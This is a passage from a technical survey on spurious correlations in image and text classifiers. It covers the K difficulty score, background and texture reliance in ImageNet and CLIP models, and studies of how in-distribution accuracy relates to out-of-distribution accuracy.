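The published values are probably averages per image, since a sum over hundreds of images would usually be much larger. K also depends on confidence. If the ERM network in the first example gave the second bird a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, K would rise from 1.1 to 2.6 per image, although the network would make the same mistakes.

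### Why the correlation is not enough

Researchers often measure the strength of a spurious correlation by mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|A), which is how much the cue A reduces uncertainty about the label Y. It depends only on the sizes of the groups. Bell and colleagues argue that the harm also depends on how easily the network can learn the cue and the label. In Waterbirds, covering the backgrounds with noise lowered K, their measure of the difficulty a cue adds, and adding noise to the birds instead raised it, although neither change affects the mutual information.

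They also built two new datasets with the same group sizes as Waterbirds, and therefore the same mutual information. Citybirds puts the birds in front of streets or farmland and has a K of 1.32, the same as Waterbirds. In Animals vs. Plants, the cue is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe, and K is only 0.22. A linear classifier on pretrained features could not identify the region better than chance, so a network was unlikely to exploit it. This is good evidence that a strong correlation does little damage when the cue is much harder to learn than the label, as Nam and colleagues found with colored digits.

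### Scores for natural and synthetic benchmarks

The table gives K for the image benchmarks, with the mutual information that Yang and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Label | Annotated cue | Mutual information | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 0.06 | 2.39 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray with no finding | Race and gender | under 0.001 | 1.35 |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 0.37 | 1.32 |
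| Colored MNIST | Digit | Color | – | 0.80 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet backgrounds | One of nine classes | None | – | −0.01 |
| NICO++ | One of 60 objects | Context | 0.11 | −0.47 |

If the logarithm is natural, a K of 2.39 means that the reweighted network typically assigns about 11 times as much probability as the ERM network does to the correct label of a worst-group portrait. K is also low for Dollar Street, a set of photos of household objects from around the world, grouped by region.

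Among the language benchmarks, K is 1.00 for CivilComments and −0.15 for MultiNLI, where the cue is the presence of negation words. The language and image scores don't belong in the same ranking, because K depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues used ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a pretrained language model, for text.

Among the image benchmarks, whether someone planted the cue is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Datasets of real portraits and real X-rays have the two highest scores. Colored MNIST, which has a planted cue, scores lower, and Animals vs. Plants has a K close to zero even though the researchers set its correlation themselves. MetaShift and Dollar Street also consist of real photographs, but the annotated cue adds little to their difficulty.

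Papers that propose new remedies mostly report results on benchmarks in the upper part of this range. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), for example, uses Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments as its standard benchmarks, all of which have a K of 0.80 or more. A reader who knows only these four would probably overestimate how often an annotated cue is the main source of difficulty.

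### Scores that mean less than they seem to

CheXpert's high K is probably not due to its cue. Race and gender are almost useless for predicting the label, and Yang and colleagues do not list spurious correlation among the dataset's problems. But about 90% of the X-rays have the same label, and weighting by group also evens out the labels, so K would rise if the problem were a rare label. Comparing weighting by group with weighting by label alone is one way to separate the two effects. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with all figures from Yang and colleagues except the last one for CheXpert, which is from Bell and colleagues.

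| Benchmark | ERM | Weighted by label only | Weighted by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 69.6% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.9% | 86.9% |
| MetaShift | 82.1% | 83.1% | 85.6% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 59.3% | 72.5% |

On CheXpert, weighting by label achieves nearly all of the improvement that weighting by group does. On CelebA it achieves a little over a third, so most of the difficulty does seem to involve gender. The comparison is rough, because the researchers also used group labels to choose the models in the last column. In CivilComments, mentions of identity predict toxicity only weakly. Yet weighting by label hurt performance on the worst group and weighting by group improved it, which suggests that these mentions do mislead the network.

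Two of the low scores are also uninformative. The version of the ImageNet background set that Bell and colleagues used has no background labels, so methods that need groups use the classes instead. The nine classes are equally common, so reweighting gives every image the same weight and is equivalent to ordinary ERM. Yang and colleagues report identical scores for reweighting and ERM on this dataset. K would therefore be about zero however much the network relied on backgrounds.

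In NICO++, some combinations of object and context have no training images, because Yang and colleagues removed those with fewer than 75 images. Weighting cannot help a group with no training examples, even if the network fails there because the context misleads it. The worst group also seems to be very small. Several methods scored exactly 25% or 33.3% in all three runs, which is impossible in a group of 50 test images. A negative K from so few images could easily be due to chance.

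The evidence against dividing benchmarks into synthetic and natural therefore comes mainly from CelebA, at the high end of K, and from MetaShift and Dollar Street, at the low end. This is less evidence than the full ranking seems to provide, but it still shows that the harm done by the annotated cue varies greatly among natural datasets. K measures this harm only within the worst group, and CelebA's worst group is so small that the dataset loses little average accuracy despite having the highest K in the table.

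### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues also ask whether each benchmark is a valid way to compare remedies. They propose three tests:

- ERM failure: an ordinarily trained network should do much better on some groups than on others. The measure is the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- Discriminative power: different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
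- Convergent validity: a benchmark should agree most with other benchmarks that have a similar K. The measure is how much the correlation between two benchmarks' scores drops for each unit of difference in K.

Waterbirds has a convergent validity of 0.41, which means its correlation with another benchmark should fall by about 0.41 for each unit of difference in K, the measure of how much difficulty a spurious cue adds. Its K is 1.07 below CelebA's, so its correlation with CelebA should be about 0.44 lower than its correlation with a benchmark of equal K, such as Citybirds.

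| Benchmark | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet backgrounds | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
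| MultiNLI | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

The ImageNet background set fails all three tests. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants pass on ERM failure and discriminative power but fail on convergent validity. Bell and colleagues stress that this is not a criticism of MultiNLI itself, which was designed to test language understanding.

The tests of ERM failure and discriminative power are sensible minimum requirements, although the paper sets no cutoffs, and a discriminative power of 2.96 passes while 2.16 fails. Convergent validity is an established idea in measurement, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies it to 56 AI benchmarks. The convergent validity test used here has two weaknesses. There are only two language benchmarks, so the scores for MultiNLI and CivilComments must come from comparisons with image benchmarks, but Bell and colleagues write that K is not comparable between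 ResNet and BERT. The test is also partly circular, because K is high where reweighting helps, and several of the compared methods are forms of reweighting or resampling. These methods will tend to do well on any two benchmarks with a high K, so the two benchmarks will tend to rank the methods similarly even if their difficulty has different causes, as it seems to on CheXpert and Waterbirds.

### What K leaves out

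K requires an accurate group label for every training example. When Bell and colleagues randomly flipped some of the background labels in Waterbirds, K became less sensitive to the correlation.

K also misses cues that nobody has annotated. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* reports that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not fully capture the spurious correlations in them. Weighting against the annotated cue may also make the network rely more on another one, as happened on UrbanCars. The reweighted network would then do badly because of that other cue, and K would understate the harm. A low K for MetaShift means the difference between indoors and outdoors matters little, but the network could still be relying on a leash or a litter box.

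K could also be low even if a network relies heavily on the cue, because reweighting, the comparison method, may change little in a network that fits every training example. Bell and colleagues recalculated K with group DRO instead of reweighting and got almost the same values, with a correlation of 0.97. Different learning rates and batch sizes also gave correlations above 0.9. K is therefore stable across these choices, but group DRO uses the same group labels as reweighting and may also change little in networks that fit every training example, so the two methods could share the same error.

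To choose a method for a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest calculating the dataset's K and using the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tested this on eight image datasets, treating each in turn as the new one. The chosen method beat group DRO, the best method on average across all the benchmarks, on six of the eight. But the mean gain in worst-group accuracy was only about 0.3 points, and on MetaShift the chosen method was 3.6 points worse. The gain was 0.6 points on Dollar Street, where vision models are known to do worse on photographs from non-Western regions. Because Dollar Street has a low K, Bell and colleagues question whether methods designed for spurious correlations are the right way to reduce that regional gap.

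## Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet classification

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) directly measured how much networks rely on the backgrounds in ImageNet photographs by cutting out objects and putting them on other backgrounds. The K score of Bell and colleagues could not show this reliance. Nobody planted the original correlations between objects and backgrounds. For example, insects appear on leaves because photographers find them there.

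### Cutting objects out of photographs

The group merged ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. ImageNet's annotations supplied a box around each object, and a standard segmentation algorithm traced the outline. From these pieces the group built seven altered versions of the dataset, including:

- Background only: strips of the surrounding background in place of the object.
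- Same class: the object on a background from another image of its own class.
- Random class: the object on a background from an image of any class.
- Next class: the object on a background from the next class in the list, so that the background always points to the same wrong answer.

Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 40% to 50% of the test images correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from the size of the box covering the object, which gives a rough idea of the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black still reached about 23% on background-only images.

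Xiao and colleagues measured the harm from a wrong background by subtracting accuracy on images with random-class backgrounds from accuracy on images with same-class backgrounds. Both sets contain pasted objects, so the difference excludes the accuracy lost to pasting. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 96.2% on the untouched photographs, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Comparing the random-background score with the score on untouched photographs would have put the harm at 19.9 points instead of 6.0.

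| Network | Training data | Untouched | Background only | Same class | Random class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | ImageNet | 91.0% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.2% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Most accurate | ImageNet | 96.8% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |
| Least accurate | Nine classes | 86.7% | 41.5% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Nine classes | 96.3% | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
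| Most accurate | Nine classes | 97.6% | 45.7% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 |

Networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes lost less accuracy than networks trained on the nine broad ones, for reasons that are not fully understood. Xiao and colleagues found that training on finer classes reduced the accuracy loss by only 2.3 points, and that adding more training images barely changed it.

The paper's most quoted figure is much more alarming. For 87.5% of the objects, the group could find some background that made a network answer with the background's class. But this is the worst choice among many. Suppose that each background fooled the network 0.5% of the time, independently of the others. With 400 backgrounds to choose from, the chance that at least one would work is

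1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Real backgrounds are less uniform than that. The most effective insect background fooled a ResNet-50 on 52% of the objects that were not insects, and most fooled it far less often. The 87.5% figure is relevant to someone who expects an attacker, but it is of little use for estimating ordinary errors.

Xiao and colleagues also concluded that networks need the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. They counted an image if the network classified the original correctly but failed when the object had a random background. Some of those backgrounds may have misled a network that would have classified the object correctly on plain gray, so 35% is probably too high.

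ImageNet-trained networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were generally also more accurate on every altered version, including background-only images. They also tended to lose less accuracy from random backgrounds, though the trend was not smooth. Better networks therefore get more information from backgrounds and are also harder to mislead with them. Training on random backgrounds, by contrast, raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it on unaltered photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues later obtained some of the same robustness by refitting only the last layer.

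### When the background is evidence

The watermark on ImageNet's cartons reveals nothing about cartons in general, but an animal's habitat often does narrow down the species. Suppose that a photograph is so blurred that the animal is equally likely to be a hare or a rabbit. In the training data, 90% of hares are in open fields and 90% of rabbits are beside hedges. If this animal is in a field, the odds that it is a hare are

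odds from the animal × odds from the habitat = 1 × (0.9 / 0.1) = 9

which is a probability of 90%. A classifier that uses the habitat gets 90% of such photographs right, and one that ignores it gets 50%.

Now suppose someone uses the classifier in a region where only 30% of hares are in fields, while 70% of rabbits are. The odds that an animal in a field is a hare become 0.3 / 0.7, a probability of 30%. The classifier still predicts "hare" with 90% confidence, and its accuracy on blurred photographs falls to 30%, which is worse than chance. If instead 60% of hares were in fields and 60% of rabbits were beside hedges, its accuracy would be 60%, so habitat would still be a useful cue, though weaker than in training.

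A wrong background should cause few errors when the object is clear. Suppose a rabbit's ears are 99 times as likely on a rabbit as on a hare. For a clear photograph of a rabbit in a field, the original classifier computes odds of 99 × (0.1 / 0.9) = 11 in favor of the rabbit and answers correctly. Xiao and colleagues note that people can recognize the object in most ImageNet photographs, which suggests that the networks gave backgrounds more weight than the evidence justified. This argument is weaker for objects that were damaged when they were cut out of their photographs.

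In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against calling every link between an object and its background spurious. For example, the surroundings of a spectacled bear help to identify it when its facial markings are partly hidden. They also cite an experiment in which Taesiri and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the objects and the backgrounds of a subset of ImageNet. The background classifier was right on nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong. This strongly suggests that backgrounds carry information the objects lack, at least when the test data resemble the training data.

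### Photographs that mislead CLIP

CLIP is a family of models trained to match images with captions. It can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with a phrase such as "a photo of a flamingo" for each class. CLIP models had done well on shifted versions of ImageNet, but researchers had designed many of those test sets around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained networks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, therefore built a test around CLIP's own weaknesses, called CounterAnimal:

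1. Collect 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings.
2. Remove unclear photographs by hand and label the backgrounds of the rest.
3. Measure one CLIP model's accuracy for each animal on each background.
4. Keep the animals for which accuracy varies by more than 5% between backgrounds. Put the background with the highest accuracy in the easy group and the one with the lowest in the hard group.

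The resulting dataset has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model used to select the photographs recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. Across all the animals, its accuracy was 30.2 points lower on the hard photographs than on the easy ones. Models of the same design with other training data lost 22 to 24 points, so some of the 30.2-point drop probably comes from using that model to select the photographs. The largest models and those trained on carefully filtered data lost less, as little as 9.4 points.

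The project's web page, under the earlier title *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, describes ImageNet-trained networks as "more robust than CLIPs", but the published results show only a modest advantage. Among models that scored about 82% on the easy group, a CLIP model lost 16.0 points and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 lost 13.6. Among those that scored about 89%, the losses were 9.4 and 7.7 points respectively. Even these differences could come from the selection of photographs, which was done with a CLIP model. *From What to How* (2025) reports the opposite ranking on another test, where CLIP withstood spurious correlations better than linear classifiers but did worse with ambiguous class names and with writing in the image.

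Researchers also disagree about whether backgrounds cause the gap at all. The hard photographs may be harder for other reasons, for example because animals on that background tend to be farther away. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by cutting out the animals, enlarging them and placing them on gray. For one large CLIP model, the gap between the groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. If the background were the only cause, the gap should have vanished. On this evidence, the background explains at most about 43% of the gap, and perhaps less, because enlarging the animals also removes differences in size.

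Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less to backgrounds. They divide an image into regions, block the model's attention to one region at a time, and see which regions support the predicted label. An error counts as background-driven if most of the support lies outside the animal. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but backgrounds drove only 6.23% of the errors in the first group and 7.26% in the second. As shares of all photographs, these come to

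0.321 × 0.0623 ≈ 2.0% and 0.466 × 0.0726 ≈ 3.4%

so background-driven errors account for 1.4 points of a 14.5-point gap. Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar labeled as a cheetah. This method probably undercounts, however. If a model looks mainly at the animal and the grassland tips the balance toward "cheetah", the error counts as a confusion between similar animals. The true share of the gap probably lies somewhere between these two estimates, which makes the raw CounterAnimal gap a poor measure of reliance on backgrounds.

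### Recognizing the object first

If context helps on some photographs and misleads on others, a system could judge the object separately before deciding whether to use the rest. Janouskova and colleagues do this with a detector that finds objects without naming them. A classifier then labels both the cropped object and the full image, and the system accepts the crop's answer if

w · p(crop) > w₁ · p(full)

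where each p is the classifier's confidence, w is the detector's score for the crop, and w₁ is its highest score in the image. In one example, CLIP labeled a cropped car "plug" with 46% confidence but the full image "car" with 80%. In another, it labeled a cropped apple correctly with 99% confidence and the full image "tennis ball" with 89%. The combined system got both right. The group reports that it usually came close to the better of its two parts, on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds alike, whereas using only the crop lowered accuracy on familiar ones. It would not rescue the blurred hare in the new region, since the full image would still produce a confident wrong answer.

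*Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024), an earlier version of the work, relied on the true label to find the right object in ImageNet's crowded scenes. Rubinstein and colleagues also had difficulty finding the right object without the label. They raised a CLIP model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0% by removing backgrounds, but they used the true label to pick out the bird. Without the label, accuracy was 86.8%. On ImageNet objects with random backgrounds, selecting the object without the label lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%.

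*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* avoids the search by working on the model's internal representations. In vision-language models, the representation of a scene is close to the sum of an object part and a background part, and training on synthetic scenes can remove the background part. This also removes any help the background would have given.

### Texture against shape

Researchers have had a similar argument about texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used only source images that all four of their networks recognized. People and networks assigned each combined image to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50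 22.1%, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Texture is a useful cue on ordinary photographs. A network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small for the outline of most objects, still had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet images. A ResNet-50 trained on images with misleading textures learned to follow shape, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, against 76.1% with normal training. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones gave 76.7%, so a network can learn more about shape without losing accuracy.

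Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion that these networks depend on texture. The texture in the test images often included colors and pieces of outline, and it covered both the object and the background, so it took up more area than the shape. People answered by clicking buttons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that people often disagreed about what the textures were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape. On a new set of images built to avoid the problem, they scored 0.80 for texture and 0.98 for shape.

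Even with better images, a cue-conflict test would measure which cue a network prefers, not how much its accuracy depends on that cue. Suppose that texture adds 3 points to the score of the class it indicates, that shape adds 2, and that the highest score wins. When the two conflict, texture always wins. In an ordinary photograph, both support the same class, which scores 5. Without the texture, that class still scores 2 and its rivals score 0, so the network loses no accuracy even though it always follows texture in a conflict. The Waterbirds networks behaved in much the same way, failing on misleading backgrounds but recognizing the same birds on gray.

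### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured dependence on each cue by weakening one at a time in 800 photographs and comparing accuracy with that on the originals. They disrupted global shape by cutting images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed color by converting the images to gray. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

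| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling small pieces of an image leaves most of the texture in place, so a network that used only texture should have lost little accuracy. The standard ResNet-50 kept little more than a quarter of its accuracy. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the texture hypothesis, although the seams between the pieces may have caused some of the drop.

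The claim that local shape matters more than texture is less secure, because the treatments were not equally strong. By the group's measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape signal. The standard network depended a fair amount on texture, since it lost a fifth of its accuracy when only about half of the texture signal was removed. Modern training reduced this dependence, and CLIP came close to the human results.

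Networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and networks for medical images depended more on color. A plowed field seen from above is largely a texture, and color can be diagnostic in a skin or tissue sample. Texture or color may therefore be part of what defines the label in these tasks, even if it looks like a superficial cue in a picture of a cat.

### Which objects the background spoils

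Average losses conceal large differences between objects. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of animal and vehicle onto eight kinds of background and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers. In the half of the classifiers used to choose the hardest backgrounds, mean accuracy on airplanes was 4.2 points lower on clouds than on plain gray, 36.5 points lower on the sea and 51.3 points lower on buildings, with the same airplanes used throughout. For dogs, no background lowered accuracy by more than 2.1 points. Nor did any background clearly raise accuracy above the level on gray, which fits the idea that context adds little when the object is large and clear.

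Li then gave each kind of object a different background, choosing the combination that was hardest for those classifiers, and tested that combination on the other half of the classifiers with new photographs. CounterAnimal lacks this second step because it uses the same pictures for choosing and testing. Among the 14 new classifiers that pasting alone hardly affected, mean accuracy was 50.3% with randomly assigned backgrounds and 43.7% with the hardest ones. The search alone therefore doesn't explain the 6.6-point loss, but most of the loss came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea.

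Backgrounds can also account for a larger share of errors when objects are small. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place 33 kinds of object on 20 backgrounds each, then varied the objects' size and position. When they shrank the objects, the share of errors driven by the background roughly doubled for many CLIP models, in one case from 23.6% to 50.7%. Some increase is reasonable because a small object provides less evidence, but the backgrounds in these images were often misleading.

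Background size can also matter because of how a classifier works. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) examines image generators used as classifiers, which choose the label that best helps them reconstruct the picture. They add up the reconstruction error over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh the object. These classifiers lost 15 to 19 points in the background tests and depended on context far more than a CLIP model did.

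None of these experiments measures whether backgrounds and textures are simpler to learn than objects and shapes, so they are better evidence about which cues are useful than about simplicity bias. They also mix combinations that rarely occur, such as a truck on the sea, with combinations that occur every day, such as an airplane parked in front of a terminal building.

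## The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

Experiments with pasted backgrounds measure what happens when a researcher breaks a cue. To measure the damage from natural shifts, several groups compared large numbers of models on test data collected at other times, in other places or from other sources. On most natural shifts, the models with the best in-distribution (ID) accuracy do as well as or better than the others on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. They would tend to do worse if models often got their high scores from cues that fail elsewhere.

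Some of the first evidence for this correlation came from re-creations of well-known test sets. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, closely following the original procedures. Models were clearly less accurate on the new images, but their new accuracy was an almost exact linear function of their original accuracy. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues found similar trends for ImageNet models on other test sets, including video frames.

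### More than 3,000 models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far the pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and older methods such as logistic regression, random forests and nearest neighbors. For each pair of datasets, they trained models on the first, measured accuracy on held-out data from both, and fitted a straight line to the results. An R² of 1 means the line fits exactly.

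| Training data | OOD test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
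| iWildCam wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's size, stopping its training early, or training it on as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 images changed its in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but the two still followed the same linear relationship.

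The fit is this close only after a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The transform replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset

If the slope is 0.9 and the offset is −0.4, a model with 90% ID accuracy, for which Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28, should have an OOD accuracy of Φ(0.9 × 1.28 − 0.4) = Φ(0.75) ≈ 77%. A model with 95% ID accuracy should score 86% OOD, so a five-point gain in ID accuracy corresponds to a gain of almost nine points in OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for some shifts, including the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, a formula of this kind predicts the OOD accuracy of any ordinarily trained model to within one point.

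### Where the line fails

The clearest exception was Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumors in tissue images and the OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The fit was also poor when the researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 images (R² = 0.44), but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. A different split of iWildCam also weakened the trend.

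Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW but followed a different line on iWildCam. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning lost less accuracy on the new test images than the usual line predicts. They could not have learned cues peculiar to CIFAR-10, so such cues probably cause part of the usual loss. The rest seems to occur because the new images are harder for current models, although people do about equally well on both sets.

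Miller and colleagues also show how a line can arise in a simple model. Let the two classes be round Gaussian clouds centered at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ, and let a linear classifier have a weight vector w of length 1. Its ID accuracy is Φ(w·μ/σ). Now let the shift change μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ to γσ. The OOD accuracy becomes

Φ( (α w·μ + β w·Δ) / (γσ) )

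In d dimensions, w·Δ is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 when d is 100,000, so the term with Δ almost vanishes, leaving a line with slope α/γ.

This derivation assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If a spurious cue reverses, the data shift along a direction that many classifiers use, so w·Δ is no longer small. The model therefore gives a reason to expect accuracy to stay on the line only when the shift leaves the main cues intact.

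### Ordinary training against methods that remove cues

If spurious cues did a lot of harm under natural shifts, methods built to remove them should beat ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested this in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* with DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs and sketches, or images from wildlife cameras in different places. The researchers trained 45,900 networks in total, holding out one domain at a time and training on the others.

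They compared ERM with eight other methods. One of these, invariant risk minimization (IRM), tries to learn features for which the same linear classifier is best in every training domain. Another, CORAL, makes the features' means and covariances similar across domains. The table gives average OOD accuracy for two ways of choosing settings such as the learning rate. Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets with a planted cue.

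| Method | Data used to choose settings | All seven datasets | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Training domains | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| IRM | Training domains | 66.0% | 51.8% |
| CORAL | Training domains | 67.2% | 51.7% |
| ERM | Test domain | 68.9% | 58.5% |
| IRM | Test domain | 69.2% | 70.2% |
| CORAL | Test domain | 69.1% | 57.6% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however the researchers chose the settings. On Colored MNIST, where color is known to mislead networks, none of the eight methods beat ERM when the researchers chose settings using the training domains. IRM helped only when they chose its settings using the test domain, which nobody can do for truly new data. Because the methods fail even on a dataset with a known harmful cue, their failure on the other datasets is weak evidence that those datasets have no such cue.

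Data augmentation also helped ERM in these experiments. Except on the two datasets of digits, training included random crops, color changes and occasional conversion to grayscale, which make some cues less reliable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such changes as a way of removing features.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets with distribution shifts from real applications. The next table covers seven of them. Its last column gives the best result from three specialized methods (CORAL, IRM and group DRO).

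| Dataset | What changes | Measure | ERM, ID | ERM, OOD | Best specialized method, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Camera location | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1, cell images | Laboratory batch | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 |
| FMoW | Year and region | Accuracy in worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Amazon reviews | Reviewer | Accuracy for reviewer at 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
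| Py150, code completion | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| CivilComments | Identity mentioned | Accuracy on worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |

For Amazon reviews and CivilComments, the ID column gives average accuracy. The specialized methods clearly helped only on CivilComments, where the groups correspond to an annotated cue.

Natural shifts can therefore reduce accuracy a lot, but it is unclear how much of the drop comes from spurious cues, because the OOD data may be harder. For example, in a WILDS dataset of wheat fields, wheat heads are harder to count where they grow closer together. To separate the two effects, Koh and colleagues added data from the test distribution to the training data where they could, and tested on the same distribution as before. On FMoW this raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%, so most of the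 gap there isn't due to harder images. But the added images may have helped by introducing new kinds of building as well as by correcting misleading cues.

WILDS also can't show how common such losses are, because Koh and colleagues included only shifts that caused large losses. They examined other natural shifts that did not noticeably lower performance, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations and sentiment classification of Yelp reviews by new users.

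### 172 pairs of datasets

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, studied a much wider range of shifts. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 copies of nine kinds of ImageNet-pretrained network on 36 datasets, which formed 172 pairs of ID and OOD data. They describe the patterns for each task but do not count them, so any counts of them here are estimates based on those descriptions.

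| Pattern | Pairs | Share | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy | about 45 | 26% | DomainNet, OfficeHome and three from WILDS |
| Similar ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy (a vertical line) | about 91 | 53% | SVIRO and Camelyon17 |
| Some pairs rising, some vertical | 24 | 14% | PACS and VLCS |
| Low OOD accuracy throughout, or no clear relation | 12 | 7% | Terra Incognita |
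| OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises | 0 | 0% | – |

The large share of vertical lines comes almost entirely from SVIRO, a dataset of simulated car interiors that accounts for 90 of the pairs. Without it, about 55% of the pairs show a rising line. Many of the rising pairs involve a shift between photographs and drawings, which is unlike the shifts in data that most deployed systems encounter.

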